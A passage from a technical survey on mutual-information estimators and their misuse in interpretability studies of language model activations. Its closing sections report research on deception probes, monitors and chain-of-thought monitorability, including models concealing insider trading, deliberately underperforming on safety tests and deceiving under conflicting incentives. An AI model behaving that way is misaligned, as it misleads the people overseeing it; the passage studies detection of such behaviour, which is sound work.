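For a continuous Z, Frenzel and Pompe extended the KSG formula. For each sample, the radius is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour when the distance is the largest of the differences in X, Y and Z. The counts nxz, nyz and nz are the numbers of other samples strictly within the radius in X and Z together, in Y and Z together, and in Z alone. The estimate is

I(X;Y|Z) ≈ ψ(k) − mean[ψ(nxz + 1) + ψ(nyz + 1) − ψ(nz + 1)].

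(The formula printed in Mesner and Shalizi's paper repeats the count for X and Z where the count for Y and Z belongs.) If Z is the same for every prompt, nz is N − 1 and the formula reduces to I₁.

Each sample contributes roughly log[k · nz/(nxz · nyz)]. Suppose 40 prompts are close to a given prompt in length. Of those 40, 10 also have a similar activation and 12 have a similar output. If activation and output were independent at that length, about 10 × 12/40 = 3 prompts would match on all three, so finding 3 is no evidence of a relationship.

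Ordinary shuffling can't test whether the conditional estimate differs from zero, because it would also break the relationship between Z and the shuffled variable. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, shuffles locally instead. For each sample, the algorithm finds a small number of nearest neighbours in Z and replaces the sample's X with the X of a randomly chosen neighbour, avoiding neighbours it has already used where possible. If Z is prompt length, activations move only between prompts of similar length. The researcher recalculates the estimate after each local shuffle and compares the original with the shuffled values, as in an ordinary permutation test. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that the test needs shuffles because the estimator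 has no tractable distribution under independence, and that it takes far more computation than tests based on correlation.

The local test lacks the exact guarantee of the ordinary one. Exchanging activations between prompts of 200 and 210 tokens, for example, slightly weakens the link between activation and length, and this can make the test falsely detect a link between activation and output. Choosing neighbours closer in Z reduces the problem but leaves fewer ways to shuffle. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves that when samples rarely share the same value of Z, any test that is valid for all distributions can have only low power. A test can be both valid and powerful only under assumptions about how smoothly the distributions change with Z. The paper's proofs that local shuffling works under such assumptions mainly cover statistics based on bins, so the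 guarantees don't automatically extend to nearest-neighbour estimates.

A researcher might try to avoid the problem by regressing the logit on length and shuffling the residuals. Berrett and Samworth warn that residuals from a fitted regression are not exchangeable, so ordinary shuffling loses its guarantee. They instead simulate new errors from an assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian, and refit the regression each time.

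#### Too many conditioning variables

Conditioning on more variables shrinks the estimate even if the true value doesn't shrink. Mesner and Shalizi prove that their estimate tends to zero as the number of coordinates in Z increases, and they note that the earlier nearest-neighbour methods do the same. When Z has many coordinates, differences in Z usually determine which samples are neighbours. The k nearest samples in Z are then also the k nearest overall, so all three marginal counts are equal and the terms in the formula cancel. If a researcher conditions on a 768-coordinate embedding of the prompt, an estimate near zero is only weak evidence that the activation contains nothing beyond the prompt's topic.

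One can also estimate conditional information by subtracting two ordinary estimates, I(X,Z;Y) − I(Z;Y), but their biases need not cancel. Andrews and Mengaldo (2026), in *When Does Text Inform?*, used this difference to measure how much a written annotation adds to a time series' recent values when predicting a later value. They had 1,279 training points and used Holmes and Nemenman's method for the error bars on KSG. As the number of dimensions approached 25, the KSG differences became negative, although the true quantity cannot be. They therefore reduced the text embeddings to 16 principal components and used at most two past values.

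With those settings, KSG correctly ranked accurate annotations as the most informative. But it gave irrelevant annotations almost the same value as deliberately wrong ones. The wrong ones were informative by design, because a forecaster could learn to predict the opposite of most of them. For activations, it is safer to reduce the activation to a probe's score and then condition on one or two well-chosen variables, such as topic and length.

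## What studies of language models measured, and what it shows about behaviour

Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 study that uses the KSG estimator to measure how much information a language model's activations carry about correctness, refusal or deception. Researchers studying these behaviours mostly train probes or compare directions in activation space. For example, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge by measuring the angles between activations at the last prompt token, using 213 matched sets of four prompts.

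The closest case with a behaviour label is the measurement of explanation scores that Sun reprints, described in an earlier section. Repeating the measurement with three and nine scores instead of five gave consistent findings. However, the formula gives a reduction in entropy even for unrelated scores, and changing the number of scores doesn't remove it.

A few other studies apply nearest-neighbour estimates to activations or embeddings, but they ask different questions.

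### Emotion directions

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models*, asked whether activations move towards a representation of a dialogue's emotion through the layers. To find a direction for each emotion at each layer, they prompted the model to interpret a dialogue, naming the correct emotion in one prompt and a random one in another. They subtracted the second prompt's activation from the first's and ran PCA on many such differences.

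Yang and colleagues represented a dialogue at each layer by projecting every token's activation onto the direction of the dialogue's labelled emotion and adding up the projections. They then used nearest-neighbour density estimates to estimate the mutual information between the resulting vector and the emotion direction. The estimates fluctuated in the early layers and rose gradually from layer 12 to layer 28, while the estimated information shared with layer 0 fell. They conclude that the model compresses its input towards the correct emotion.

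The true mutual information is the same at every layer because both variables contain the label, so the rise can't reflect a change in it. A projection onto a direction is a multiple of that direction, so you can tell from the projected vector which of the 32 emotions the researchers used, unless the vector is zero or two emotions lie along the same line. The true mutual information is therefore the entropy of the labels, which is 5 bits if the emotions are equally common. This would be true even if the activations were random noise.

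Another version replaced the labelled emotion's direction with the average of the directions for that emotion and its closest neighbours. When the average includes all 32 emotions, every dialogue has the same target, so the true mutual information is zero. The estimate still changed from layer to layer, so at least in this case it was measuring something other than mutual information.

The formulas could also mean that the study paired the coordinates of the two vectors within a single dialogue. The vectors would then be exact multiples of each other. Without rescaling, the estimate would depend on the size of the multiple, which can change with depth and dialogue length.

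Yang and colleagues don't report the number of dialogues, the value of k, error bars or a comparison with shuffled data. A simple check would be to assign each dialogue a random emotion, project its activations onto that emotion's direction and repeat the estimate. If the curve still rose after layer 12, the rise would not depend on the emotion in the dialogue. A probe trained on other dialogues would avoid the problem, because its score can be computed without the dialogue's own label.

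Even an accurate estimate would measure information about the dataset's label rather than the model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the accuracy tests, named the labelled emotion in only 35% of dialogues.

### Embeddings of stolen models and varied answers

In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use KSG to detect stolen models. An attacker can copy a model by sending it many queries and training a new network on the responses. To check a suspicious model, the owner runs both models on the same inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings. A high estimate suggests that the suspicious model is a copy.

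The owner also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the original model's embeddings. Shen and colleagues prove that the mutual information then cannot exceed

β = nΔ²/(2σ²),

where n is the number of independent entries in the data and Δ is the largest distance between the embeddings of neighbouring inputs. They set the threshold for calling a model a copy somewhat below β, and report better detection than earlier methods.

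The KSG estimate may separate copies from independent models even though the true mutual information doesn't. If an independent model's embedding identifies the input exactly, it contains as much information about the noisy embedding as the input does, and a perfect copy could contain no more. KSG can still separate the two, probably because a copy places the same inputs close together as the original does, while an independent model arranges them differently. The estimate is useful here as a measure of how similarly two models arrange inputs, but it is misleading as a measure of how much information they share.

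Shen and colleagues bound the chance of missing a copy, and their bound shrinks exponentially with the number of test inputs. The bound also depends on how far the true mutual information is above the threshold and on how much one input can change the estimate. Bounds of this kind limit an estimate's scatter but not its bias, so this one holds only to the extent that KSG is accurate on the embeddings.

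*UpSkill* (2026) uses KSG in a training reward that encourages a model to solve problems in varied ways. For each prompt, it estimates the mutual information between an answer's embedding and the number identifying the strategy that the training procedure assigned. If the software treats the strategy number as a quantity, the estimate depends on how the strategies happen to be numbered, as it does for behaviour labels coded as numbers. In that case, the reward may still encourage variety, but the estimate isn't a reliable measure of mutual information in bits.

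To judge whether a study has enough data for KSG, Andrews and Mengaldo cite a conservative limit of √(N/2) dimensions for N samples and a liberal limit of N/5. With 10,000 samples, these allow about 70 and 2,000 dimensions. But in the benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, KSG recovered only about 10% of the mutual information between two variables with 25 coordinates each, using 10,000 samples. A study can therefore meet both limits and still report an estimate that is far too low.

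### "Information peaks" in reasoning

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* that a model's activations become much more informative about the correct answer at a few steps in its reasoning. They took last-layer activations from six reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters working on 100 mathematics problems. These peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of the steps and often coincided with words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

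Their measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), not mutual information. HSIC compares two tables of similarities. One table, K, contains the similarity of every pair of activations, calculated as exp(−distance²/(2σ²)), and the other, L, contains the same for the answers. The estimate from n samples is

HSIC = trace(K H L H)/(n − 1)²,

where the matrix H subtracts the row and column averages. HSIC is large when pairs with similar activations also tend to have similar answers. With this kernel, its true value is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so it can detect dependence. But it isn't in bits, and it changes with the scale of the activations and the bandwidth σ, which Qian and colleagues chose by searching between 50 and 400.

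The formula can't produce a value above 1, because no similarity exceeds 1. But the published averages range from 0.04 to 4.04, so the calculation must include some further scaling. The average is 0.13 for a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.35 for one built on Qwen2.5 14B, but this difference can't mean that the Qwen model's activations contain 26 times as much information about the answers.

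It is also unclear what the calculation uses as samples. Measuring dependence requires many pairs of activation and answer vectors, but each published curve covers one problem, which supplies only one pair per step. If the calculation treats the coordinates of the two vectors as the samples, a peak shows that the vectors have similar patterns, not that activations at that step predict the answer across problems.

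Qian and colleagues also stopped the models from writing the peak words, and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell significantly. Blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. This is good evidence that words like "Wait" help the models reason, although "So" and "Wait" may be more common than the comparison tokens. It is weaker evidence about the peaks, because blocking a word changes the text that the model reasons with, regardless of what the activation contained.

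*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses HSIC, with a calibrated bandwidth, and calls it mutual information. Its results are therefore a different quantity from KSG estimates.

In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) used another kernel measure, which calculates entropy from the eigenvalues of the similarity table. They used it to compare the activation at the last token with the embedding of the correct next token. In GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on number sequences, the measure rose and then fell sharply at the last layer. They interpret the peak as the point where the network holds its most general knowledge, and the fall as a shift towards memorised patterns.

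| Layer | Measure | Accuracy on familiar kinds of sequence | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100% | 41.4% |

The accuracies don't fit this interpretation well. On unfamiliar sequences, accuracy fell mostly between layers 10 and 11, where the measure didn't change, and barely fell when the measure halved. On familiar sequences, accuracy was perfect at layer 12, so the activation must carry the answer's full entropy, which is 3.7 bits if the 13 possible answers are equally common. The measure therefore can't be read as bits, and its drop at the last layer doesn't show that information about the answer disappeared. The drop could come from activations pointing in more similar directions.

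### Planning measured through learned codes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* studied models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small. The researchers trained a network to replace each group of activations with one code from a finite list. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and applied the mutual information formula for categorical variables. They did not estimate mutual information from the raw activations because the activations have too many coordinates and the estimates vary too much.

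The researchers first studied how far ahead the models plan by estimating the mutual information between a code for all the activations at the prompt and a code for the last-layer activation at each later token. On text generated from a simple grammar, the mutual information ten tokens ahead was about a fifth of its value for the next token. On a task that required finding a path through a graph, the mutual information was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal.

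They also asked whether a model that writes one correct path retains information about another. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common apart from the fixed endpoints. The prompt's code had more mutual information with the unused correct path than with the decoy:

| Training method and task | Unused path relative to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, short paths | 7.60 times | 92% |
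| Several tokens, short paths | 6.29 times | 88% |
| Next token, long paths | 1.45 times | 60% |
| Several tokens, long paths | 1.82 times | 85% |

The prompt lists the edges of all three paths, so a model that only stored the prompt would have information about all of them. The difference must come from what the codes retain. The codes are trained to reconstruct the activations, so they keep the differences that matter most for reconstruction. The result therefore suggests that the unused correct path affects the activations more than the decoy does. This supports the claim that the models encode alternatives, but not the claim that they weigh them before choosing.

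The researchers compare the estimates only within an experiment, because the absolute values depend on the number of codes and on what the compression discards. They prefer this method to probes because a probe can add abilities of its own, but they acknowledge that their estimates also depend on how the learned compressor encodes the activations.

### Recovering the input tokens

In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) measured how well a model's embeddings preserve the text it reads. They trained a linear decoder to recover the tokens and tested it with seven models on 200 texts per dataset. On news articles, the score for recovered tokens was 0.88 for RoBERTa-large, which reads text in both directions, and 0.77 for Llama 2, which reads from left to right.

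They convert the share of tokens recovered, P, into a lower bound on the average mutual information per token:

P log(|V| − 1) − H_b(P),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and H_b(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability P. The formula assumes that all tokens are equally common, which is far from true of real text. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and commas make up 5% of the text. A decoder that always guesses a comma ignores the embedding and is right 5% of the time, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.46 bit. Using the actual entropy of the tokens, H(t), avoids this error:

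H(t) − (1 − P) log(|V| − 1) − H_b(P).

Wang and colleagues also find that in left-to-right models, recovery of the input tokens improves with depth and then worsens in the late layers, a decline they call forgetting. The tokens are probably still encoded there but harder for a linear decoder to read, since distinct prompts almost always have distinct activations. These results concern the model's input and don't show what the model will do.

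### Information that is present but not used

*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to use the information, and using it must enable the system's behaviour. Mutual information above zero satisfies only the first condition.

A mathematics question determines its correct answer, so an activation that identifies the question has the highest possible mutual information with the answer before the model has done any reasoning. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the question from the activation and solve it, but the model may be unable to.

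The distinction affects a theorem that Qian and colleagues use to explain their peaks. They prove that the chance of a wrong answer is at most half the entropy of the correct answer given all the activations. If the activations identify the question, this entropy is zero, and the theorem implies that the model never makes a mistake. The proof assumes that the model always gives the most probable answer given its activations, which only the ideal reader can do. Measuring the information that a specified kind of probe can use avoids assuming an ideal reader, but it still doesn't show what information the model uses.

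*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examines cases where a model knows what someone is entitled to but a prompt encourages it to deceive them. Information about the entitlement could still be decoded from Qwen3.5-27B before it responded, but the study doesn't treat this as evidence of belief or of what caused the deception. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that written reasoning can help a monitor only if it has non-zero mutual information with the output, given the prompt, and that this condition isn't sufficient.

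### Changing the activation to test its use

A researcher can test whether a model uses some information by changing the activation and checking whether the behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues did this by adding the labelled emotion's direction to the activations or subtracting it. The model reads the prompt at step 0 and writes the answer in the later steps.

| Change | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
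| None | | 35.4% |
| Subtract | 0 | 14.1% |
| Subtract | 0 to 3 | 14.1% |
| Subtract | 4 and 5 | 11.4% |
| Subtract | 0, 4 and 5 | 3.0% |
| Add | 4 and 5 | 81.9% |

The directions affect the answer. Subtracting them at steps 0, 4 and 5 reduced the model's accuracy to chance, which is 3.1% for 32 equally common emotions. Subtracting them at steps 1 to 3 made no difference, probably because the answer begins with the word "Emotion" and a colon, and the emotion comes later.

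However, the experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on these directions. Adding the correct emotion's direction gives the model the answer, so accuracy could rise to 82% even if the unmodified model never used that direction. Subtracting it pushes the model away from the correct answer, so accuracy could also fall even if the unmodified model never used it. The experiment also compared steps rather than layers, so it doesn't test the claim about what happens after layer 12.

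A more convincing test would remove the information without favouring any answer:

1. Find the emotion directions using one set of dialogues, and run the test on another.
2. Set each activation's components along those directions to their average values, so that they no longer differ between dialogues.
3. Make changes of the same size along random directions, and check that they do less harm.
4. Check that the model can still do unrelated tasks, such as naming the topic.

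The researcher can also replace those components with ones from a dialogue that has a different emotion. If the model uses them, its answer should switch to that emotion. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use them, or it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) applies this kind of replacement, known as patching, to small transformers that read a number, a base and a digit position. In a five-layer model, patching in the digit-position information from another prompt made the output match that prompt's answer 99.87% of the time. Patching in the number or base information never changed the original answer. The digit-position result is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a fall in accuracy would be, because the change was specific and predictable.

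*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) looks for signs of future deception in activations from before the decisive step, using a test that compares the distributions of activations in honest and deceptive runs. It then shifts the activations in suspicious runs towards honesty. If this reduces deception, shifting activations in that direction can influence the behaviour, but the signal the detector found may still not be what caused the deception.

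### Deception probes and bits

Studies of deception probes report how well the probe detects deception, not how many bits of information the activation carries. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested probes on deceptive behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

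Mutual information depends on how common deception is, unlike AUROC. Suppose a probe flags 97% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. If half of all responses are deceptive, the flag provides 0.86 bit of information out of a possible 1. If only 1% are deceptive, it provides 0.057 bit out of a possible 0.081, and about half of the responses it flags are honest. For deciding whether to deploy a monitor, the detection and false-alarm rates are more useful than mutual information alone.

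A high detection rate also does not show what the probe is detecting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their probe sometimes reacts to the topic of deception rather than the intent to deceive, and they consider its performance insufficient for a robust defence. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on deceptive answers about geography reached a perfect AUROC on science and history, but notes that the probe may be recognising the prompt template. Estimating mutual information would not resolve this, because the estimate would also include any information about the label contained in the template.
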